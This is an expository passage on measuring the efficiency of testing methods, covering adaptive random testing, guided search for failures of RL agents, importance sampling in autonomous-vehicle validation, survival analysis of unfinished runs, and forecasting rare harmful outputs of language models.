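Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that this overhead makes adaptive random testing impractical in most situations. They also objected that all the published evidence in its favour came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. They ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 programs, each with a small fault inserted automatically. One program, which classifies triangles, failed on about one input in 66,000. According to Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella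 (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, random testing in that study took 10.3 milliseconds on average to find a failure in this program, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, about 280,000 times as long. The number of samples the two methods needed did not differ significantly.

The failure rate matters so much because rarer failures mean longer runs. If the failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 66,000, random testing has 66 times as much work to do, but the number of distance calculations in adaptive random testing rises more than 4,000-fold. Huang and colleagues quote an earlier survey's claim that low failure rates favour adaptive random testing when it is judged by the F-measure. If so, the method scores best on the F-measure in the cases where it is slowest.

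The criticism of the earlier evidence was largely fair. Of the 70 papers in the 2020 survey that simulated failures, more than half used 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 as their lowest failure rate, and only one went as low as 1 in 100,000. Inserted faults also often produce high failure rates. When Huang and colleagues reran the 3,727 programs for their 2023 paper, more than half failed on over 1% of inputs, and they excluded those programs, as Arcuri and Briand had done.

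Arcuri and Briand also looked at the P-measure for small sets of samples, where the distance calculations take little time. Adaptive random testing did better than random testing, but its chance of finding a failure was still low. At a failure rate of 1 in 66,000, 50 random samples have a 0.08% chance of including a failure, so even doubling that chance would help little.

One of the papers they criticised came from a group at ETH Zurich, which had extended adaptive random testing to object-oriented programs under the name ARTOO. The paper reported that ARTOO needed fewer samples to find a first fault but took 1.6 times as long. Meyer replied for the group in *Testing insights*. He pointed out that the paper had stated the extra time prominently, in two table captions, but agreed that the number of samples to a first fault is not a particularly useful criterion. He argued that total time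 is what matters, and that the best measure of a testing strategy is how many faults it uncovers as a function of time.

Meyer disputed the rest of the criticism, that all the evidence came from simulations or unrealistic cases. The ETH group had tested software already in use and found faults that programmers had really made. Meyer also distrusts any conclusion drawn from inserted faults, because the tools that insert them are good at imitating typing errors, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, while the interesting faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. This is a reasonable worry, but it applies equally to the original experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used inserted faults. The objection about time also stands, because ARTOO was slower than random testing on real software too.

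### Counting time instead of samples

The F-time is the total time a method takes to find its first failure, including the time it spends choosing samples. Reporting it would have settled much of this argument early on, but researchers rarely did. Of the 131 papers with experiments in the 2020 survey, 73% reported the F-measure and about 8% reported the F-time.

Whether careful choosing saves time depends on how long it takes to run a sample. Arcuri and Briand worked out the break-even point by assuming that adaptive random testing halves the number of samples, from 1/p to 1/(2p):

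1. The method saves 1/(2p) samples.
2. With ten candidates per choice, it needs about 10 × (1/(2p))² ÷ 2 distance calculations.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 2.5/p. The method saves time only if running a sample takes more than 2.5/p times as long as calculating a distance.

For the triangle program, running a sample would have to take about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation. Arcuri and Briand thought this highly unlikely in practice. It is unlikely for a function that runs in microseconds, but if a distance calculation takes a microsecond, the threshold is only a sixth of a second, and many driving simulations take longer. At the 2% failure rate of the driving pool, the ratio needs to be only about 125, so the time spent choosing samples would hardly matter to the developer. It matters more whether spreading the scenarios out would halve the number of samples.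 According to Huang and colleagues, adaptive random testing works best when there are few input variables and the failures lie in a small number of compact regions. A traffic scenario can have dozens of variables.

Biagiola and colleagues found a way to spread samples out with less computation. Their method keeps a running count of every pair of adjacent characters in the inputs tried so far. It picks the candidate that would give those counts the highest entropy, meaning the most even spread over many different pairs. Because it doesn't compare each candidate with every earlier input, the work per choice stays about the same as the run gets longer. They tried it on a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, with an inserted fault that made it fail on about one input in 1,000. They then repeated the experiment with a 10-millisecond delay added to each sample, to imitate a slower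 program.

| Method | Samples to first failure | Time without delay | Time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 985 | 0.10 s | 13.5 s |
| Adaptive, comparing every pair of inputs | 252 | 70 s | not tested |
| Adaptive, using character counts | 168 | 0.46 s | 3.3 s |

The character-count method needed about a sixth as many samples as random testing, with or without a delay. It was four times faster than random testing when there was a delay, but took more than four times as long when there wasn't.

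At a failure rate of 1 in 66,000, it needed about ten times fewer samples than random testing but still took longer when there was no delay. At 1 in 100, it needed more samples than random testing, 123 against 100. (The published times for the two lowest failure rates look unreliable. The method supposedly finished sooner with the delay than without it, although it needed more samples with the delay in one of the two cases.)

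### A predictor trained on weaker agents

The gains that Uesato and colleagues reported in 2018 for their predictor, trained on the failures of earlier versions of each agent, were far larger than anything in the dispute over adaptive random testing. They tested five humanoid agents and five driving agents, which had to steer a car around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes to a first failure:

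| Setting | Result among the five agents | Random testing | Predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Lowest | 200 | 3 | 65 |
| Driving | Median | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Driving | Highest | 2,700 | 11 | 250 |
| Humanoid | Lowest | 60,000 | 19 | 2,100 |
| Humanoid | Median | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | Highest | 180,000 | 56 | 3,800 |

(Each column has its own lowest, median and highest value, so a row doesn't describe one agent, and the ratios don't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

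Uesato and colleagues calculated these figures from failure rates instead of timing thousands of separate searches. They ran 5 million random episodes and 20,000 guided ones for each agent, then took the inverse of the share that failed. This works because the predictor doesn't change during the search, so every guided episode has the same chance of failing. The ratio of 3,100 between first-failure times is therefore also a ratio of yields. The random figure for the median humanoid comes from only about 45 failures, so its typical error is about 15%.

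The size of the gain depended partly on how many starting positions the predictor scored before each episode. For the humanoid, it scored 10,000 random positions, and Uesato and colleagues ran the riskiest. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, only about one batch in 11 would contain a failing position, so even a perfect predictor would have needed about 11 episodes to find a failure. The actual predictor needed 33. With batches of 1,000, the median gain would have been roughly 700-fold, and with batches of 100,000, about 7,400-fold. They deliberately didn't tune the batch size for the main results, because a real tester has only one search.

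They also tested the most reliable saved version of each humanoid agent, as judged by the predictor, because they were interested in rare failures. That was a sensible choice for their purpose, but it raises the 1/p limit on the ratio. The predictor would probably have had a smaller advantage on less reliable versions.

The gains were smaller when measured in time. For the median driving agent, random testing took 2.7 hours to find a failure. The guided search took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, making it 27 times faster. On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making it 61 times faster. (An appendix gives the training time as 50 minutes, which would make it about 82 times faster.) Training accounts for most of the difference between 3,100 and 61, but guided episodes also took longer. Each took about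 11 seconds on the humanoid, compared with 2.5 for a random one, presumably because the predictor had to score 10,000 positions first.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Replaying old training failures takes almost no extra effort, and on the humanoid it needed a median of only 10,000 episodes to find a failure. Against that baseline, the predictor's gain is roughly 300-fold instead of 3,100-fold. Replay didn't help in the driving setting, because the agents had trained on unusually hard tracks. Fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on could occur in the test, and none of those caused a failure.

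The predictor's gains were smaller for estimating the failure rate. To estimate it with 95% confidence, the predictor reduced the episodes needed by a factor of 14 for driving, from 11,000 to 750, and by a factor of 34 for the humanoid, from 510,000 to 15,000.

Finding failures quickly also helps in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method soon found failures in the weaker versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

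### Runs that end without a failure

The F-measure assumes that every run continues until it finds a failure, but in practice many runs use up their budget first. Suppose the driving developer gives two methods five runs each, with a budget of 50 samples per run. The guided method finds its first failure after 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 samples. Random testing finds one after 8, 17 and 39 samples, and two of its runs find nothing. The efficiency ratio depends on what the developer does with those two runs:

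| Treatment of the unfinished runs | Random testing | Guided method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 21.3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Count each as 50 samples | 32.8 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Divide all samples by the number of successful runs | 54.7 | 5 | 10.9 |

Leaving out unfinished runs makes the weaker method look better than it is, because it has more of them and they would have needed the most samples. This can make even a very bad method look acceptable. If only 0.2% of a method's samples fail, more than 90% of its runs will find nothing in 50 samples, but the few that succeed will take about 25 samples on average. Random testing, which finds failures ten times as often, averages 21 in its successful runs. Counting each unfinished run as 50 samples is less misleading but still understates the number needed.

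The last row of the table avoids this problem. Random testing used 8 + 17 + 39 + 50 + 50 = 164 samples and had three successful runs, so it needed about 55 samples per success, close to the true average of 50. If every sample has the same chance of failing, this calculation gives the right answer on average for any budget, apart from a small error when there are few runs.

When a method's chances vary between runs, the same figure instead means the expected number of samples used if the method is run up to its budget and restarted from scratch until it finds a failure. For example, the method that settles on one region of the pool lands half the time where a quarter of the scenarios fail and half the time where none do. A successful run needs about 4 samples once it has settled, so counting only successful runs makes the method look 12 times better than random testing. But with a budget of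 400 samples per run, each success comes with an average of one run that finds nothing, so the true expected number is about 404 samples, eight times worse than random testing. Restarting after 20 samples reduces it to about 24, half that of random testing. Comparisons of first-failure times should therefore state the budget per run.

Another safeguard is to run random testing alongside a guided method. Uesato and colleagues suggest this for estimating failure rates, where it requires at most twice as many samples as random testing alone. The same limit applies to a search that alternates between guided and random samples, because it finds a failure no later than its random half does.

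Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their solution, survival analysis, also works for testing. The most common version, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, tracks the share of runs that have not yet found a failure. Suppose one of the two unfinished random runs stopped after 20 samples because the simulator crashed. One of the five runs finds a failure at sample 8, so the share drops to 80%. One of the remaining four finds a failure at sample 17, and the share drops to 60%. The crashed run counts in the estimate up to sample 20 and then leaves the calculation, so two runs remain. One of them finds a failure at sample 39, which halves the share to 30%. The median wait is 39 samples, the point where the share first falls below half.

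*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) used this approach to compare seven fuzzers, which are programs that look for faults by feeding software many automatically generated inputs. The researchers put 118 known faults into seven widely used programs and gave each fuzzer ten 24-hour runs on each program. All seven fuzzers reliably triggered 17 of the faults, but many other faults took so long that some runs ended without finding them. Of the 43 faults that at least one fuzzer triggered, 19 took more than 20 hours to trigger on average.

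Running the fuzzers for longer changed their ranking. In the 24-hour runs, honggfuzz triggered faults fastest. When Hazimeh and colleagues extended the runs to seven days, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 additional faults that honggfuzz never triggered, and performed better overall.

For some faults, no run of any fuzzer succeeded, so the estimated share of unsuccessful runs stayed at 100% throughout. Neither remedy can produce an average wait in that case. If the samples were random, the tester can still add up the samples from all the runs and apply the 3/n bound. For a guided method, the tester can report only how many runs they tried and how long each lasted.

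## Judging a method by how precisely it estimates the failure rate

Some decisions require an estimate of how often a system fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots about terrain. If a search finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which the warning comes too late, that proves the system has a fault. But a certification authority also has to know how often the fleet encounters those conditions before it can compare the system with a reliability threshold. A developer who plans to repair the fault may still need the rate, because they may have to certify how often the repaired system still fails.

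*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) points out that for a car in city traffic it is trivial to show that some failure exists, so what matters is how often failures occur and which kinds are most likely. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) reserves yield for searches that only have to find failures, and judges an estimate of the failure rate by its relative error. Its method supplements the US aviation regulator's certification process for the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

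### What a given precision costs

An error of 0.1 percentage points is small if the failure rate is 2% and enormous if it is one in a million, so testers state precision relative to the rate. The relative half-width, r, is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the rate. An estimate of 2% with r = 0.3 has an interval from 1.4% to 2.6%. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive the number of random samples needed to reach a given r:

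1. Score each sample 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The scores average p, and their variance is p(1 − p).
2. The average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. The confidence interval extends z standard deviations to each side, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%.
4. Dividing that distance by p gives r = z√((1 − p)/(pn)). Solving for n gives n = (z/r)² × (1 − p)/p.

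For the pool of driving scenarios, with p = 2%, reaching r = 0.3 at 90% confidence takes about 1,470 samples (if each scenario returns to the pool after use). Those samples would contain about 30 failures. When failures are rare, the number of failures needed is almost the same at any failure rate, because multiplying n by p leaves (z/r)² × (1 − p), and 1 − p is close to 1:

| Relative half-width | Failures needed at 90% confidence | Failures needed at 95% confidence |
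|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 271 | 384 |

The efficiency ratio on this measure is the number of samples random testing needs to reach a given r, divided by the number the other method needs. The 14- and 34-fold gains that Uesato and colleagues reported for their predictor are ratios of this kind, but with a tolerance of a factor of three instead of a relative half-width. If a method samples the same way throughout, the ratio doesn't depend on the precision the tester chooses, because the factor (z/r)² applies to both methods and cancels out.

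### Weighting the failures

A guided method draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each sample a weight, the probability that the case occurs in ordinary use divided by the probability that the method draws it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose a predictor flags 1,000 of the 10,000 driving scenarios as dangerous. The flagged scenarios contain 180 of the 200 failures, and the other 9,000 contain 20. Random testing would take 10% of its samples from the flagged group. The developer takes 50%, so each flagged scenario comes up five times as often as in random testing and gets a weight of 1/5, or 0.2. The unflagged scenarios make up 50% of the samples instead of 90%, so each gets a weight of 90/50, or 1.8.

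In 1,000 samples, the developer can expect 90 failures from the flagged group, with weights that add up to 18, and 1.1 from the rest, with weights that add up to 2. Dividing the total weight of 20 by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of 2%.

The precision of the estimate depends on the variance of the scores, where a pass scores 0 and a failure scores its weight. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. The squared weights of the 90 flagged failures add up to 3.6, and so do those of the 1.1 unflagged ones. Dividing the total of 7.2 by 1,000 gives 0.0072, and subtracting 0.02² leaves 0.0068. Random testing has a variance of 0.0196, so it needs 2.9 times as many samples for the same precision. This gain is smaller than the 4.6-fold increase in yield.

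A single unflagged failure adds as much to the variance as 81 flagged ones, because its weight is nine times as large. This limits how far the developer should concentrate on the flagged group:

| Share of samples from the flagged group | Yield | Yield ratio | Samples needed for r = 0.3 | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random testing) | 2.0% | 1 | 1,470 | 1 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 4.6 | 510 | 2.9 |
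| 90% | 16.2% | 8.1 | 1,470 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 17.8% | 8.9 | 13,600 | 0.1 |

At 90%, the method finds failures eight times as often as random testing but estimates the failure rate no more precisely. At 99%, it has the highest yield in the table but needs nine times as many samples as random testing to reach the same precision.

The two ratios differ because the weights are uneven. If the standard deviation of the failures' weights is c times their average, the gain in precision is roughly the yield ratio divided by 1 + c², as long as the yield is fairly low. An ideal method would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in ordinary use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this method without already knowing all the failures, but designers try to approximate it.

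### A 2,100-fold gain in simulated traffic

Zhao and colleagues used importance sampling to test how a simulated car responds when other drivers cut in, based on 403,581 recorded lane changes. They reported that the method sped up testing by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000, by which they meant that 1,000 simulated miles contain as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. This factor describes how often dangerous situations arise, not how precisely the method estimates the failure rate.

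*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) makes it possible to compare the two. It simulated a self-driving car among other vehicles whose behaviour followed recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that one nearby vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. Each test's weight is the product of one factor per time step. For example, if human drivers would cut in once in 10,000 times at a given moment, and the network raises the chance to one in ten, a cut-in at that step multiplies the weight by 0.001.

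In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway in each test. Random testing needed 190 million tests to reach r = 0.3, about 2,100 times as many as the 91,000 the guided method needed on average. The car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million random tests, so at 90% confidence the formula also gives 30/(1.58 × 10⁻⁷), or 190 million, for random testing.

The guided traffic made the car crash in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic did. At that rate, 91,000 guided tests would produce about 290 crashes, but random testing needs only 30 crashes to estimate the crash rate as precisely. Yield therefore overstates the method's advantage in estimating the crash rate by a factor of almost ten. By the rule above, the weights of the guided crashes must have had a standard deviation about three times their average.

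The gain of 2,100 is an estimate. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million random tests but saw only about 37 crashes, which determines the crash rate to within about 27%. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1,600 to 2,900. The crash rate for guided testing is based on far more crashes, about 10,000 in 3.15 million tests.

The gain also depends on what counts as one test. On a three-lane highway, lengthening each test from 400 metres to 25 kilometres reduced the gain from 2,300 to 940. Random testing needed roughly 40 million kilometres in total either way, but the guided method needed about 18,000 kilometres in short tests and 45,000 in long ones.

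### The test-track figures

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, while a simulator supplied virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached r = 0.3 after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The baselines for random testing were 25 million and 21 million tests, about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many. The paper's claim that testing can be up to 10⁵ times faster comes from these results.

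Nobody drove those millions of random tests. The paper's table of simulation results describes its random-testing counts as obtained "according to the Monte Carlo method", meaning the formula above. The main text gives no separate derivation for the tracks, so the track baselines presumably come from the same formula. Under that formula, they correspond to 1.2 and 1.4 crashes per million tests. If those rates came from the guided tests, the same few tests determine both numbers in the ratio.

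The main text doesn't give the number of crashes on the tracks either, but the reported precision implies a minimum. If k of the n tests end in a crash and all the crashes have equal weights, then r = z√(1/k − 1/n). Reaching r = 0.3 with 90% confidence therefore takes at least about 25 crashes in 156 tests, or 24 in 117, and uneven weights would require more. The maximum is one crash per test.

The track experiments also used simpler models of how other drivers behave. Feng and colleagues explain that, with the original models, the guided method would still have needed around 10,000 loops of the track, too many for an academic group. Because the traffic models changed, the jump in gain from 2,000 to more than 100,000 doesn't show that the method works better on real tracks than in simulation.

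### Missed failures and false precision

Suppose the driving developer trusts the predictor completely and draws only flagged scenarios. Each has a weight of 0.1, and 18% of them fail, so the estimate settles at 1.8% instead of the true 2%, no matter how many samples are drawn. Because the weights are all equal, the apparent variance is very low. The developer would reach an apparent r of 0.3 after about 140 samples and conclude that the method is 11 times as efficient as random testing. If they calculated the baseline from their own estimate of 1.8%, the apparent gain would rise to 12, because random testing needs more samples to reach the same r when the failure rate is lower.

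Taking 1% of the samples from the unflagged group makes the estimate correct on average, but hardly helps in practice. An unflagged failure would turn up about once in 45,000 samples and would have a weight of 90. A run of 2,000 samples has a 96% chance of containing none. The developer would then typically report a rate of 1.8% with a 90% confidence interval from 1.66% to 1.94%, which excludes the true rate. In the other 4% of runs, the estimate would jump to about 6%.

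Here the predictor misses only a tenth of the failures, but the error can be much larger. For example, a drone might crash in any gust more than three standard deviations from the average, whether from the left or the right. A method that has found only the crashes on the right might centre its samples on strong gusts from that side. It would then draw a dangerous gust from the left about once in a billion samples, and that sample would have a weight of more than 700,000. In any realistic run, the estimate would be half the true rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the measured error is still likely to look acceptable in such cases, so the results would not reveal the problem.

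They then tried several standard methods on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. One method, which fitted a single bell curve to the failures it had found, gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was under 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting, which repeatedly restarts the search from the samples that came closest to failing, gave estimates 30–40% too low. Fitting two bell curves instead of one gave good results, but a tester wouldn't normally know how many regions there are.

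Training can even push a method towards this mistake. Feng and colleagues rewarded their neural network for making the variance small, so a crash with a large weight brought a large penalty while a test without a crash brought none. If the network learns only from tests that it has itself steered, it can reduce the penalty by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate, and the crashes it misses never enter its training data. When the team tried this, the share of tests that ended in a crash rose substantially, which would look like an improvement if judged by yield, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

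To prevent this, Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise drove as humans do. The resulting estimate agreed with their random tests. This is strong evidence against a large missed region, but the random tests produced only 37 crashes, so a region containing a tenth of all crashes could have gone unnoticed. On the test tracks, they had no random tests to compare with.

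Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method. This also limits the damage, because no weight can exceed 2 if half the samples come from ordinary use. But when failures are very rare, the random half will seldom find the ones the guided method misses.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. Their method counts every case as a potential failure unless a known pass rules it out. This assumes that making a failing case more extreme never turns it into a pass. In a simulation of one car following another, they calculate that testing whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million would take 400 seconds instead of 3.7 months. That speedup is for finding a bound, which may not be close to the actual failure rate.

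Stopping early can also make an estimate look too precise. Ray and Thakkar point out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who keeps checking the interval and stops as soon as it looks narrow enough will miss the true rate more often than the stated confidence implies. When the weights are very uneven, the tester tends to stop before a failure with a large weight arrives. Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to reach r = 0.3, which is open to this problem, particularly on the tracks, where the counts were very small.

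### Comparing estimates with a known rate

The most direct way to check a method is to apply it to a system whose failure rate is known. Sinha and colleagues measured the failure rates of several simulated systems with up to 50 million random tests each. They then gave each estimation method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations, ran it 10 times, and reported its average squared relative error. For random testing, this error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so dividing it by another method's error gives the gain in precision.

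For a rocket that missed its landing pad about once in 43,000 attempts, Sinha and colleagues' method reduced the error from random testing's 1.10 to 0.010, a factor of about 108. For a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, the factor was only 2.6. Multilevel splitting did worse than random testing on the car, with an error of 0.54 compared with 0.24. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the failure region, which made it hard for the method to explore.

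The random testing result was probably also lucky. The car failed about once in 62,000 tests, so even 100,000 tests give an expected squared error of about 0.6. Multilevel splitting may therefore be no worse than random testing in the long run, and the full method's gain may be larger than 2.6.

In theory, the advantage of their method grows as failures become rarer, in proportion to 1/(p × (log p)²), where p is the failure rate. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million would increase the advantage about 250-fold. When failures are common, the method has little advantage. In one of their artificial problems, random testing was more efficient at failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

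### Rare behaviour in language models

For language models, the failure rate can mean the chance that a particular request produces a bad answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small or medium-sized open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Most of these requests therefore have a low but nonzero failure rate.

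To estimate those rates, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so they could calculate the weights directly. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They base their claim of a 10- to 20-fold gain on this result.

That figure compares two budgets, but the larger one is too small to check the estimate for the rarest behaviour. According to the paper, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary answers contain one failure on average and often none, and checking the estimate to within 30% would take about 300,000. The gain at such rates could be much larger than 20, or the estimates could be less accurate than they look. Rewording a request can also change its failure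 rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the failure rate users will encounter.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by measuring the failure rate of each request in a small test set, then using the ten highest rates to predict the highest rate in a much larger set. This works because the negative logarithm of the highest rate tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

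For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests will produce the bad behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

In tests on Claude models from 2024, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests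 instead of only the worst ones. This advantage is important for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

Calling this a 100-fold gain in efficiency and comparing it with the figures for importance sampling would be misleading, because a factor of ten is a much looser target than r = 0.3. To estimate a failure rate to within a factor of ten with 90% confidence, a tester who samples at random needs enough samples to expect 2.3 failures, compared with 30 for r = 0.3. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, and Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only on sets of requests up to 1,000 times larger than the original. For most of the misuse forecasts, they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

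### Proving part of the system safe

Random samples from the safe parts of a system are mostly wasted. A tester who could prove that those parts never fail would need to sample only the rest. Ray and Thakkar do this for small computer programs by combining sampling with symbolic analysis, a way to analyze together all the inputs that follow the same path through a program.

In the paper's example, a safety monitor receives a whole number as input, and small numbers are much more common than large ones. Every input below 50 leads straight to the answer "safe", and an automated solver can prove this in one step. The remaining inputs make up 0.57% of ordinary use and go through a calculation that the solver can't analyse. Sampling only from those inputs makes each sample about 175 times as informative.

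This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to certify a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion uses, random testing needs 3 billion samples without a failure. If the solver proves that all but a thousandth of ordinary use is safe, 3 million samples from the remainder are enough. If it leaves only a millionth unproven, 3,000 are enough. Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures but did not run the tests.

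The method also avoids the misleadingly narrow interval that importance sampling gives when it misses a region. Its error bound has two parts, one for the uncertainty in the regions it has sampled and one for the regions it has neither sampled nor proved safe. The second part assumes that everything in those regions could fail, so an overlooked region widens the reported interval.

In one experiment, a condition held for 0.67% of inputs, and the task was to decide whether that rate was above or below a given threshold. The combined method took about 520 samples, however close the threshold was to the true rate. Random testing was still inconclusive after 200,000 samples when the two were within 0.05 percentage points of each other.

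The results were more mixed on 126 programs from a software verification contest. The combined method gave the narrower interval on 64 programs and random testing on 62. Random testing's median half-width was much smaller, at 0.0005 against 0.0030, but the combined method found the exact failure rate for 59 programs, which random testing can't do. In a separate experiment, random testing was more efficient once the failure rate rose above about 1%, because the proofs took more effort than they saved. The driving pool's 2% failure rate would fall in that range.

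For now, the method handles only small programs that work with whole numbers and always give the same output for the same input. The tester must also know how often each input occurs in ordinary use. The contest programs came without this information, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers were more common. Under a different assumption, the same programs would have different failure rates, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

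## Judging a method by how many different failures it finds

A developer who tests in order to repair should count different faults rather than individual failures, because fixing one fault, such as the driving system's trouble with heavy rain, removes all the failures that fault causes.

Suppose the 200 failures in the pool come from ten faults. Heavy rain causes 120 of them, four other faults cause 40, 20, 10 and 5, and the remaining five faults cause one each. If a fault makes a share pᵢ of random samples fail, n samples reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of faults found (if each scenario returns to the pool after use):

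| Random samples | Failures found | Different faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 8.2 |

Ten times as many samples produce ten times as many failures, but only three or four more faults.

Counting faults is harder than counting failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out that programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and that countless changes could fix the same failures. Two teams debugging the same program might therefore list different faults. Frankl and colleagues instead work with failure regions, each of which is the set of inputs that one repair turns from failing to passing. Testers who can't wait for the repairs have to count something else, such as the places where a program crashes or the prompts on which a language model misbehaves.

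### Two ways to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots how much a method has found against the number of samples it has used. With two methods on the same plot, a tester can compare them vertically, by how much each has found after a given number of samples, or horizontally, by how many samples each needs to reach a given target.

If the baseline is a straight line through zero, both readings give the same efficiency ratio. Suppose random testing finds r failures per sample, and a guided method has found G failures after n samples. Random testing would have found rn failures in n samples, so the vertical ratio is G/(rn). It would need G/r samples to find G failures, so the horizontal ratio is (G/r)/n, which is the same number. This holds for any shape of the guided method's curve, as long as the count of failures includes repeats and the supply of random cases is unlimited.

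A curve that counts different faults flattens even for random testing, and the ratios then differ. Suppose the developer replaces the pool with a generator of new scenarios, and the system has so many faults that random testing finds 10 log₁₀(n) of them in n samples. (With a 2% failure rate, this can only hold from about 2,000 samples on, because earlier there are too few failures.) A guided generator that triggers every fault ten times as often finds as many faults in n samples as random testing finds in 10n, which is 10 log₁₀(10n) = 10 log₁₀(n) + 10.

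| Samples | Random testing finds | Guided generator finds | Vertical ratio | Samples random testing needs to catch up | Horizontal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33 | 43 | 1.30 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

After 10,000 samples, the developer could truthfully report that the guided generator is ten times faster or that it finds 25% more faults.

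*COCO* (2016), a guide to comparing optimisation algorithms, recommends the horizontal reading because a ratio of running times has a clear meaning, while a ratio of quality scores usually doesn't. That argument is weaker for faults, since 50 faults really are 25% more than 40. The horizontal reading is also sensitive to luck where the curve is flat. In the example, doubling the number of samples finds three more faults, so a method that finds three extra faults by chance will look twice as fast. If the baseline never reaches the target, the tester can only report a lower limit on the ratio.

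A team with a fixed release date should care more about the vertical ratio, because it can't use any time that a faster method would save after that date. A team that tests until it reaches a target can use all the time a faster method saves.

### More machines and few new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured learning curves on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer in six-hour runs on 263 programs from Google's testing service and on 25 programs that each contain a known vulnerability. They ran another fuzzer, AFL, on six large programs for at least four days each.

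One study found that adding machines proportionally reduces the time needed to find a given set of bugs, so twice as many machines find them in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling adds roughly the same number of new bugs, as on the 10 log₁₀(n) curve.

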